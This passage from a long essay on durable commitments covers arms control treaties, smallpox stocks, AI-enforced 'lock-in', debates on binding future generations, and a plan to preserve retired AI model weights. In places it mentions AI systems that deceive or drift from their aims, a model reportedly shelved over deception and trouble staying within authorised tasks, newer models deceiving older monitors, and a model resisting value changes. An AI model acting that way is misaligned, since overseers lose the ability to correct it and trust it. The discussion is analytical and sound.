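| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1988 | 2 | Inspectors until 2001 | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2011 | 2 | Inspectors until 2020 | 3 months | Expired in February 2026 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. It originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This removed the risk that it would lapse, but the countries without nuclear weapons lost their best source of pressure on the five to disarm, which was the threat to let the treaty end.

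North Korea is the only member to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but sanctions were not enough to make the government stop. In Iraq, inspectors missed a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they visited only the sites the government had declared. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections. An AI agency would need similarly wide inspection rights from the start, because a government that wanted to cheat would use a data centre it had not declared.

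Good verification did not preserve the treaties that ended. President George W. Bush gave notice in 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he wanted to build defences against missiles from other countries, which the treaty prohibited. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Inspections under the intermediate-range treaty had stopped 13 years before the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, so inspectors could not settle the dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate but has outlived all three bilateral treaties. The Soviet Union used it as cover for an enormous weapons programme. Verification seems to matter more for whether members comply with a treaty than for how long it lasts.

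Exit clauses explain even less. All five treaties let a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires half as much notice as two of the treaties that ended. New START had a fixed end date and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after invading Ukraine and before the treaty expired, so a longer term might have preserved only the text.

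Of the possible explanations for why some arms control treaties last, the interests of the great powers fit the record best. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the advantage of the five countries allowed to keep their nuclear weapons, and most other members are safer if their neighbours have none. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty bound the United States and Russia while China, which had not signed it, built the kind of missile it banned. The number of members also matters, because either member can end a bilateral treaty alone. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other members still had good reason to stay.

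Even with many members, a halt on AI would be as fragile as a bilateral treaty, because it would collapse if either the United States or China left. If each of the two had a 2% chance of leaving every year, the halt would have a 45% chance of lasting 20 years and a 13% chance of lasting 50. For a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, each country's annual risk of leaving would have to be about 0.26%.

### Whether each side would want to stay

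Critics of a moratorium argue that each country would do better by breaking it, whatever the others did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that this depends on such things as how much the winner would gain and how uncertain the outcome is.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two evenly matched countries are racing to build superintelligence, and that winning is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth −10. If anyone builds it, there is some risk of a disaster that is worth −100 to each country and leaves no winner. If both halt, each gets 0.

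| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We halt, 10% risk of disaster | 0 | −19 |
| We race, 10% risk of disaster | −1 | −10 |
| We halt, 5% risk of disaster | 0 | −14.5 |
| We race, 5% risk of disaster | 4.5 | −5 |

At a 10% risk, each country wants to halt if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it is not. Inspectors could then sustain the treaty just by showing each side that the other was complying. At a 5% risk, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the treaty would need a serious threat of punishment as well as inspections. With these numbers, the threshold between the two cases is about 9%.

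A long halt would therefore have to survive changes in what leaders believe. A new president who put the risk at 3% would consider the treaty a bad bargain, though a predecessor had been glad to sign it. Good safety research could lower leaders' estimates of the risk by making AI less dangerous, and then the halt ought to end. But if wishful thinking lowered their estimates, it would weaken support for the treaty just as much.

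### Vetoes and exits

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to keep both the United States and China in by giving them control. They would be the only initial members of its governing council, and each could veto any decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 countries that could order an inspection of a suspicious site by majority vote. The United States would be unlikely to let such a council send inspectors into its military data centres, so the smaller council is probably more realistic.

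It also has a major weakness. Under the later draft, China and the United States must both agree before anyone inspects a suspicious site, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. Both would still receive all the agency's data and could use their own spies and satellites. If one became convinced that the other was cheating, the draft would let it act alone, eventually even by sabotaging or bombing the other's data centres, though it should normally first try sanctions or the UN Security Council, where both countries also have vetoes. A neutral panel that could order inspections, but not punish anyone, would give the two governments something to try before an attack.

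The AI agreement has a better exit clause than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left with its reactor and plutonium. A country leaving the AI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and the machines for making more. The United States seems very unlikely to do this voluntarily, since its companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on those chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which new chips would have licences that expire unless several countries renew them. If one country left, the others could refuse to renew its licences without having to send anybody into that country.

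### The two smallpox collections

The World Health Organization, the UN's health agency, authorises the American and Russian smallpox collections, in Atlanta and Siberia, and inspects both about every two years. The arrangement has lasted since the early 1980s, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Russian collection's move from Moscow to Siberia in 1994. No virus is known to have escaped from either collection.

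That is a good record for something so dangerous, but outsiders could see only part of what the custodians did. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had produced tons of smallpox as a weapon. The official list was also incomplete. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom at a government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s.

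The smallpox collections were supposed to be temporary. In 1996 WHO's member states set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying them. In 1999 they postponed it to 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they dropped the fixed date so that research could continue. They have discussed the question several times since without setting a new date. Supporters of keeping the virus want to test vaccines and drugs against it, in case smallpox returns from a hidden stock or a laboratory that builds it from scratch. Opponents reply that scientists already have its genetic sequence and that keeping the virus longer adds to the risk of an accident or theft.

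Both sides have a case, but the side that wanted to delay destroying the smallpox virus didn't need to persuade the other, because the virus stayed in storage whenever WHO's members failed to agree. Each postponement also had almost no downside for the members. The United States and Russia both wanted to keep their collections, which probably explains the careful storage as well as the delays. WHO's other members could ask the two countries to destroy the virus but could not force them to.

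Governments that agreed to store a dangerous AI model until they had decided its future could easily end up keeping it indefinitely. To avoid this, they could require each custodian to delete its copy on a fixed date unless most members voted to keep it. Either the United States or China could likewise prolong a halt on research after the reasons for it had gone, because the draft agreement would require both to consent before the restrictions ended.

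### The position in late 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He had already expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor, who may have other priorities, will be in office for most of that year. A Secretary-General can call meetings and embarrass governments but cannot make them sign anything.

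Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", so a company that skipped a test could say that testing had not been appropriate. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and its wording is as loose as that of many earlier company pledges.

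Who stays out of an AI treaty matters more than how the treaty is worded. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step.

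The incident alerts may be the easiest part of the Paris Call to extend. Every developer gains from hearing about the others' failures, and the United States and China could join an alert system long before either would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. A small permanent staff could run the system and would notice if a member stopped reporting.

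## Whether AI could fix an institution's purpose in place, and whether it should

The people who run an institution eventually retire or die, and their successors may want something different. Some researchers think advanced AI could solve this problem, because an institution run by AI might pursue its founders' purpose for far longer than the Catholic Church has existed. If they are right, AI could preserve a safety commitment for as long as its makers wanted, but it could also preserve a terrible commitment for just as long.

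### How an AI institution might last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They assume that somebody has built it, and they leave open whether anybody would want to build such institutions.

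The argument begins with storing the purpose. A written charter contains little information, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of a new technology. But an AI could question the founders at length about how their rules apply to difficult cases, and custodians could then store the whole AI.

Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose a machine holds three copies of each binary digit, each copy has a 1% chance of changing each year, and the machine then resets all three to match the majority. The majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. Real storage is much more reliable, and copies on several continents would survive a fire or earthquake that destroyed one building.

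The institution also needs staff who share its purpose. AI workers might not want the salaries and status that tempted Michels's officials, but they would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting the AIs to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For a hard decision, the institution could consult fresh copies of the original AI.

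Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. They think the arguments about storage and defence are solid, but are less sure that an AI's aims would stay fixed.

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant country that trains an AGI to enforce its constitution and gives it authority over police and military robots. Officials could reload the original AGI to check its successors. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's AIs were trying to do.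 Neither country could then withdraw easily, which is how several arms control treaties ended.

MacAskill also thinks a government could become permanent in stages. It might be secure for only 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. With a 90% chance of surviving each stage, the government would have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or 10,230 years, and would eventually fail. If its chance of failing instead halved at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

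He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and others who take the idea seriously have been more cautious. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century, but he listed it among the case's weakest points in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it.

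### What copies cannot do

Mortality may explain less institutional change than the argument suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways.

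Most AI stewards would also lack the military dominance that the argument depends on. The Knesset got rid of Israel's commissioner for future generations by leaving his post empty, and it could have done the same to an immortal AI. Perfect memory would help keep a 50-year promise from drifting inside the institution, but it would not stop a government from cutting off the institution's money or electricity.

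Keeping an exact copy of a text also does not fix its meaning. Lawyers disagree about whether a constitution's original meaning should bind later judges or whether that meaning can change with a society's values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Catholics now lend at interest, although the words of *Vix Pervenit* have not changed since 1745.

A stored AI can preserve an institution's purpose better than a text can because it can answer questions. Suppose that in 2030 several governments ban "training" above a certain size and store an AI to interpret the ban. In 2060 a company builds a system that learns continuously from its users, with no separate training stage. The AI has to catch up on 30 years of computer science before it can rule, and whoever writes its briefing may decide how it rules.

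Finnveden and colleagues foresee this problem. They would brief many copies of the AI differently, let them argue, and treat a ruling that depends on the order of the arguments as a sign of drift. This reduces random mistakes. If each of nine copies had a 20% chance of error and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. But copies of the same AI probably share its blind spots. If one misconception misled all nine in a tenth of cases, adding more copies would not help in those cases.

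If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution could refuse to consider the argument that divides them, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology so that no new questions arise. That might keep its purpose stable, but few people would accept it for the sake of a safety promise.

Exact storage also preserves the founders' mistakes. Norway's constitution once banned Jews from the country, and parliament could lift the ban because no machine was enforcing it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But a vote offers little protection if the institution can shape what voters want. MacAskill points out that most future beings may be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator might not need to suppress a population designed to approve of him.

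### The models of 2026

AI models of late 2026 are probably not dependable enough to guard anything important alone. The tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI caught these faults before release, but an AI guarding a commitment for decades would face situations that nobody had tested.

Even rare failures would add up. Suppose an AI interpreter made one important ruling a month for 50 years, and each ruling had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of violating its instructions. The chance that all 600 rulings followed the instructions would be less than 1%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a failure rate of about one in 5,700. Supervisors would catch some failures, so the real requirement might be less strict.

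Nobody can be sure an AI's aims will stay the same as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be spread across many habits of thought. If an AI's aims are spread out in the same way, new experiences might occasionally shift them. Its aims also depend on other concepts, so an AI told to prevent dangerous research might behave differently if its idea of danger changed.

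A model that resisted changes to its values might avoid this drift and so preserve a good promise, but the same resistance would make a bad promise much harder to correct.

### Trusting AI to guard promises about AI

Using AI to enforce a halt on dangerous AI is partly circular. Governments would want the halt because nobody could yet make powerful AI reliably do what its developers intend, but they could trust an AI to enforce it only if somebody had solved that problem.

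Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this. An enforcer needs only roughly human-level ability, and its makers could spend years studying it with slow, expensive methods. They would not have to keep up with reckless competitors, because a dominant institution could stop anyone from using unsafe systems. But stopping the use of unsafe systems is the purpose of a halt on research, so somebody would have to enforce the halt by other means while the enforcer was being built. A newer model might also easily deceive an older, well-understood one.

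A regulator could use AI more safely for work that people can check. A model could compare each new version of a company's safety policy with the last and publish every change. This would probably have exposed the exception that Anthropic widened in a footnote in 2024. The regulator should use models from several developers, because if it used only one developer's models, it might depend on that company to report its own breaches. If the models failed, people could still read the documents.

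### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the dead

Even a perfectly reliable enforcer would face the old objection that people should not have to live under the rules of the dead. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson concluded that each generation could manage the world as it liked, but could not leave its debts to the next.

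Jefferson calculated how long a generation's authority should last. According to the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, half the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years and argued that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after that time. People live longer now, so the same method would probably give more than 30 years in a rich country.

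Jefferson thought a power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a law in force after most people had stopped wanting it. He thought a law should need fresh support to continue. In 1824 he was still arguing that a new majority could change its predecessors' laws and institutions as it pleased, except for the "inherent and unalienable rights of man".

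In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit what the dead have built and owe something in return. Debts taken on to repel an invasion also benefit the unborn, and he thought the existing debt of the United States was perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit. He added that nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts. His test was that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits. A promise to store old AI models would easily meet that test if storage stayed cheap and secure, but a promise to keep a dangerous model for ever might not.

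Madison also feared that expiry dates would make property lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end, and that people would fight over what should replace those laws. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. Without some such assumption, he argued, even majority rule would need the express agreement of everyone who came of age. But silence is evidence of consent only if people can object, and it would stop being evidence if an AI prevented opposition or created citizens who never wanted to object.

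In an 1869 essay on endowments, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V* (1967), John Stuart Mill argued that the state should respect a founder's wishes for a fixed term, perhaps 50 or 100 years, unless they did clear public harm. After that, the state could change the purpose even if the old one still worked, which goes further than cy-près. The money would have to go to another permanent purpose, so that a government short of cash would not be tempted to spend it. Mill thought it a superstition that someone who had owned land 500 years earlier could decide its use for ever. But he opposed giving the state control from the start, because private endowments try things that a majority would not pay for.

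### Ulysses and his crew

The usual defence of binding the future draws on the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. The political theorist Jon Elster used it to explain why a rational person might limit his later choices. A country's citizens might likewise protect basic rights while they are calm, knowing that they could panic later.

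The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails, and Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out his main objections. Ulysses knew that his later self would be irrational, but a later majority may disagree with an earlier one in good faith. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, while judges have to decide what an abstract right means. Waldron adds that a compulsory delay would deal with most panics and still leave the final decision to the majority. Elster himself later accepted that constitution-makers often bind other people rather than themselves.

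In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron also finds an inconsistency in entrenching rights against voters. Recognising that people have rights expresses some confidence in their moral judgement, so it is odd to distrust them to make laws about those rights. Waldron (2006) limits the case to societies that have working democratic institutions and are committed to rights, and treats other societies separately. A parliament that an AI company had captured would not meet those conditions.

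Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how consent can be compatible with pre-empting later consent. He answers that some constraints give people powers they would otherwise lack. A crowd cannot decide anything until it has a procedure, and it would never get further if it reopened the procedure every time. Earlier generations that fix the rules for elections therefore make it easier for later ones to govern themselves.

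Waldron replies that choosing a procedure is different from ruling out particular decisions. Kis thinks the difference is smaller than it looks, because people may choose one procedure over another to avoid bad decisions. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, whose members use their own judgement and may disagree with most voters. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, also defends precommitment, but has to answer another of Waldron's points, that people could vote to abolish democracy. A founding vote alone therefore doesn't justify a permanent rule.

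### Promises that leave a choice

Holmes's argument gives much more support to AI promises that preserve later people's choices than to those that make the choice for them.

| Promise or decision | What later people could still do | Consent or review needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of tests and policies | Use or ignore them | Little, beyond privacy and security rules |
| Delay releasing a model | Release it later | A date for a new decision |
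| Halt a line of research | Resume it | Regular public votes |
| Store a dangerous model | Study it or delete it | A clear power to delete it |
| Delete a model | Train a similar one, at a cost | An outside check beforehand |
| Publish a model's weights | Very little, since nobody can recall them | Approval from outside the company |
| Give an AI irreversible power to enforce a rule | Nothing, if it works | Consent that the unborn cannot give |

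Preserving a choice can still cause harm. If a halt delayed a cure for cancer by 20 years, many people would die before anyone could reverse the decision. Delay can also become permanent by default, as it has for the two smallpox collections. Supporters of a halt should therefore have to keep defending it to the people it harms.

Regular votes make a promise less likely to last. If a halt needed renewing every 10 years and had a 90% chance of passing each vote, it would have about a 66% chance of reaching its 50th year. That risk may be worth accepting for the sake of consent, but what happens after a deadlock matters a great deal. Jefferson would let the halt lapse. Madison's worry about gaps in the law seems stronger here, because a dangerous model released during a lapse might do permanent harm, while legislators could end an unnecessary halt the following year. The halt should continue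 until a majority votes to end it, and the law should require legislators to hold that vote.

For an AI enforcer, the safer default is for its authority to end unless people renew it. People should also be able to suspend it immediately if it malfunctions, with human inspectors taking over. Abolishing the underlying rule could require two votes in parliament, with an election in between. This would give a panic time to pass, but the enforcer could keep the commitment in place only as long as voters allowed it.

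## What made commitments last, compared across the cases

If an AI enforcer's authority can lapse, human institutions need to be ready to take over. Ten kinds of institution have track records, though the bodies that oversee AI companies have very short ones.

| Institution | Survival of the body | Survival of the promise | Main way of failing | Power to enforce | AI task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
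| AI companies alone | Listed firms have a half-life of about ten years | Mostly the cheap ones | The board rewrites the pledge | Full, over themselves | Storing weights while in business |
| Charitable trusts | Can exceed 200 years | Money outlasts the original activity | Terms go out of date, or nobody checks the trustees | Strong, over their own property | Holding money, weights or shares |
| Overseers of AI companies | 3 to 11 years so far | Too early to tell, but OpenAI's profit caps have gone | Staff and investors back the managers | They choose directors, and OpenAI's can halt a release | Delaying a release |
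| Catholic Church and abbeys | Nearly 2,000 years; abbeys average about 500 | Secrecy of confession held, ban on interest did not | Exceptions add up; rulers close abbeys | Mainly moral | Keeping part of a key |
| Universities | Many exceed 500 years; institutes inside them can close within 20 | Religious purposes mostly gone | Gradual drift, or the host loses interest | Almost none | Records, measurement and training |
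| Central banks | Federal Reserve since 1913; its two predecessors lasted 20 years each | Low inflation, where politicians obey the law | Dismissals and political pressure | Strong but narrow | A model for a regulator with one clear task |
| Constitutional courts | Half of constitutions last 19 years or less | Best where an organisation defends it | A new majority replaces the judges | Can void laws, if officials obey | Duties that a judge can check |
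| Offices for future generations | Israel's worked for five years; Wales's continues | Advice given, seldom decisive | Vacancy or demotion | Delay and embarrassment | Reporting on specific promises |
| Nuclear custodians | American rules count on no more than 100 years | Depends mostly on the design of the site | People forget, or the design is wrong | Control of the site | Safeguards that work unattended |
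| Treaty organisations | More than a third have died since 1815 | Lasts while it suits the great powers | A major member leaves | Inspection, with members left to punish | A halt across several countries |

Several of these entries are judgements, since nobody has tracked a random sample of old commitments. Still, an institution's age was a poor guide to whether it kept its commitments. Those that lasted mostly demanded little of the institution that made them.

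Central banks are a partial exception, because they have often kept inflation low even when that required high interest rates. But those rates hurt borrowers and the unemployed most, while the bank's own staff keep their jobs. The German judges who made parliament plan further emissions cuts also did not have to make the cuts themselves. A steward probably finds it easier to uphold a hard promise when the hardship falls on others. That is a good reason to entrust AI promises to a steward outside the companies that make them, but the companies would then have a reason to weaken that steward.

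### Rules, terms of office and dates

Making a commitment hard to amend protects it only if no single group is likely to gain the power to change it alone. Franklin's fund in Boston survived because the city and the legislature could not end it early without a court's consent. The same kind of protection failed in Hungary, where one party won enough seats to amend the constitution by itself.

Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described, the majority of shareholders needed to override Anthropic's trust rises over time. This is a sensible way to correct early mistakes without leaving the rules easy to change for ever. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's special stock to go away. KSL reports that even then, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

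Staggered terms have slowed presidents who wanted control of the Federal Reserve. In Hungary, the government got around the judges' long terms by adding four seats to the court and filling them. Dividing the power of appointment can produce deadlock, as it did in Poland when presidents refused to swear in judges whom parliament had elected. Divided appointment works better if the rules fix the number of seats and let each member stay until a successor arrives. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they have little protection of this kind. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that they can renew those terms without limit, so a few people could run the trust for decades.

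An end date worked for Julius Rosenwald's fund, which closed before its deadline, but not for the last stocks of smallpox virus, which were kept whenever the World Health Organization's members failed to agree to destroy them.

### People who can object

Young Germans with the right to sue won a stricter climate law. Elon Musk had the money to sue OpenAI over its move away from its original structure, but a jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk also owned a competitor, which made him an awkward representative of the public. OpenAI had finished restructuring seven months before the verdict, so even a victory might have come too late to undo all of it.

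The people most useful for keeping a promise in force are probably an organised group that would lose if it were broken. The county and local charities fought hard to keep the Buck Trust's money in Marin. OpenAI's alignment team also stood to lose the computing power it had been promised, and reportedly asked for it repeatedly without success. The team could complain or resign, but it could not make managers provide the computing power. Other groups may lose more if a company keeps its promise than if it breaks it, as many OpenAI employees thought they would when the board dismissed Sam Altman.

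### Money, measurement and training

Having its own money helped Harvard resist the federal government for longer than most universities could have. But the Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds it could not spend, because its parent faculty at Oxford controlled hiring. A steward therefore needs both a large enough endowment and the legal power to use it. Wealth can also attract the people a steward most needs to keep out. Bavaria's government, for example, began seizing the property of the country's abbeys in 1802.

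A measurable promise has worked fairly well for central banks, since anyone can compare inflation with the target. But measurement only makes a breach visible and doesn't punish it. Google's ban on AI for weapons was also fairly clear, and Google removed it.

Frequent checks can still help a great deal when a steward can repair the damage. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled two copies of the same data on disks that sometimes develop hidden faults. If nobody looked for the faults, the chance of losing the data within 50 years was 79%. Checking the same disks three times a year and repairing any faults reduced it to 0.8%. Checks would help in the same way with a promise to preserve model weights, but less with a promise not to release a dangerous model, because nobody can undo a release.

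Slow selection and training seem to have helped Benedictine abbeys, but the monks who abused children at Ettal had gone through the same process. Long training can teach loyalty to colleagues as well as to a purpose. An AI inspectorate that trained its staff for years would still need outsiders to inspect it.

### Two lists of survivors

*Deep-time organizations* (Hanusch and Biermann, 2020) lists 12 patterns that help institutions last. They include restricting who can join or hold power and sticking to a few core activities, according to Jehn's summary. Many of the organisations could also call on the state in a crisis. Hamburg's fire insurer, for example, nearly went bankrupt after a great fire and survived on a government loan.

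Restricted entry fits the Benedictine evidence, and keeping to a few activities fits the evidence that narrow, clear duties succeeded. Close ties to the state may help an AI inspectorate survive, but they are harder to recommend because a government that rescues an inspectorate can also tell it to be lenient.

The list has no comparison group, which limits what it can show about why organisations last. If 90% of all organisations ever founded had rich patrons, and patrons made no difference to survival, a sample of 12 survivors would still include about 11 with rich patrons. Hanusch and Biermann rightly call their principles "initial" and say that further research would have to support them.

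In 2019, Alexander Rose, executive director of the Long Now Foundation, an American nonprofit that is building a clock to run for 10,000 years, began studying the foundation's long-standing interest, long-lived institutions, more formally. His *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions* describes a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old, 3,100 of them in Japan. The numbers closely match a 2008 Bank of Korea count, which ISB, an Indian business school, gives as 5,586 companies, 3,146 of them Japanese. In a separate survey of 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% made or sold alcohol.

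Rose finds it curious that 90% of the companies over 200 years old have 300 employees or fewer. But more than 99% of all companies in the European Union have fewer than 250, so the old companies may be larger than average. The Japanese figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many Japanese companies failed, or whether Japan keeps better records. And a company's survival is little evidence that it can keep a difficult commitment, since a brewery open since 1700 may have promised little beyond beer. Long Now concedes that the most famous survivors, such as the Catholic Church, offer some of the lessons that are hardest to apply elsewhere.

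One of Rose's examples, the Ise Shrine in Japan, is more useful because it concerns a practice. Carpenters rebuild the shrine's wooden temples every 20 years. The work takes eight years, which gives older carpenters time to train their successors on a real building. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than a century from the 1460s, but people later resumed it. Engineers could similarly move an old AI model to new hardware every few years and use the job to train the next team. If a team only guarded a sealed archive, it might find after 30 years that nobody knew how to run the model inside.

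### The arithmetic of several stewards

Suppose three archives each hold a copy of a model, and each archive has about a 2% chance of failing each year, which gives it a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If their risks are independent, the chance that all three fail within 50 years is 0.64³, or 26%, so the chance that at least one lasts is 74%.

Now suppose one funder pays for all three archives, and half of each archive's annual risk is the risk that the funder withdraws. Each archive is as likely to survive as before. But the funder has about a 61% chance of continuing for 50 years, and if it does, each archive has about a 60% chance of lasting. The chance that at least one archive survives therefore falls to 0.61 × (1 − 0.40³), or 57%.

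| Part of the 2% annual risk that all three share | At least one lasts 50 years | All three last 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| Half | 57% | 13% |
| Three quarters | 46% | 22% |
| All | 36% | 36% |

Institutions that share a jurisdiction can all fail at once, as can those that share a funder. Dozens of abbeys had their own abbots and lands, but they were of little use as backups for one another because one government could close them all. Baker and colleagues mention a data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over, but staff could not get there through the chaos and it eventually stopped too. In their model, making one fault much more likely to follow another raised the 50-year risk of losing the data from 0.8% to 7.8%.

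Shared ideology is harder to spot. Three AI safety nonprofits could have different funders and work in different countries but hire from the same few university groups. If people in those groups came to believe that old AI models should be deleted, all three nonprofits might break their promises to preserve the models, within a few years of each other. At least one steward should therefore have a different reason for doing the job, such as a national library's duty to keep records.

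The 74% figure also assumes that any one surviving steward is enough, which may be true if each holds a copy of the same file. If one steward stores the weights, another interprets the promise and a third enforces it, the promise needs all three, and the chance that they all last is only 5% if their risks are independent. The sole survivor might be an archive that can prove a company broke its promise but has no right to sue.

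Replacing stewards that fail helps much more than adding new ones. Suppose that whenever one of the three fails, the other two replace it within a year, and that the promise is lost only if at least two fail in the same year. If each steward has an independent 2% risk of failing each year, the annual chance of losing the promise is about 0.12%, so it has a 94% chance of lasting 50 years. If a quarter of each steward's risk comes from events that would close all three at once, such as a war, the chance of lasting 50 years drops to about 75%. These numbers assume that each replacement is as faithful as the original, which is optimistic.

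### One promise and several bodies

Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights is a good candidate for a combined arrangement, since it costs little to keep and the company has already begun to retire models. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The promise currently lasts only as long as the company does. A stronger version would preserve each retired model for 50 years whatever happened to Anthropic, unless the model became too dangerous to keep.

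A charitable trust would own and keep encrypted copies of each model in three countries, along with the software and documents needed to run them. Anthropic would hand over the copies when it retired the model, so that no creditor could later claim them. Five other bodies, such as an abbey and several national libraries, would each hold one part of the key, and any three parts would open the archive. No country would have more than two of the five parts.

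All three copies would depend on that one key. If each part had a 2% chance of being lost every year and nobody replaced lost parts, the chance of still having three parts after 50 years would be only about 26%. Cryptographers can issue a fresh set of parts without ever putting the key together. Doing this every five years, and replacing any holder that had failed, would raise the chance to about 93%.

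If the vaults cost $3 million a year to run, the trust would need an endowment of about $100 million. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to retain about $117 billion from its share sales, so the endowment would take less than a tenth of 1% of that money. Anthropic should give cash rather than its own shares, which would lose value just as the company was failing.

A separate panel of five would interpret the promise. A university, a national academy of sciences, an association of archivists, a group of AI evaluators and Anthropic would each choose one member for a single ten-year term, with one term ending every two years. The panel would decide who could study a model and whether it had become too dangerous to keep. Deleting a model would require four votes and published reasons, but the panel could vote within hours if thieves were close to stealing a copy.

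Courts would enforce the promise under a contract between Anthropic and the trust. An association of researchers whose work depends partly on old models would have the right to sue and a fund to pay its lawyers. An independent engineer would restore every model once a year and publish the result. Anthropic would also deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to hand over a model. If the trust, the panel or the association collapsed, the other two would choose its successor from a list agreed in advance.

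### An attack by a hostile government

A hostile government could first stop the copies from leaving the country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but a later government could write a stricter one. Anthropic would therefore have to send the copies abroad while that was still legal.

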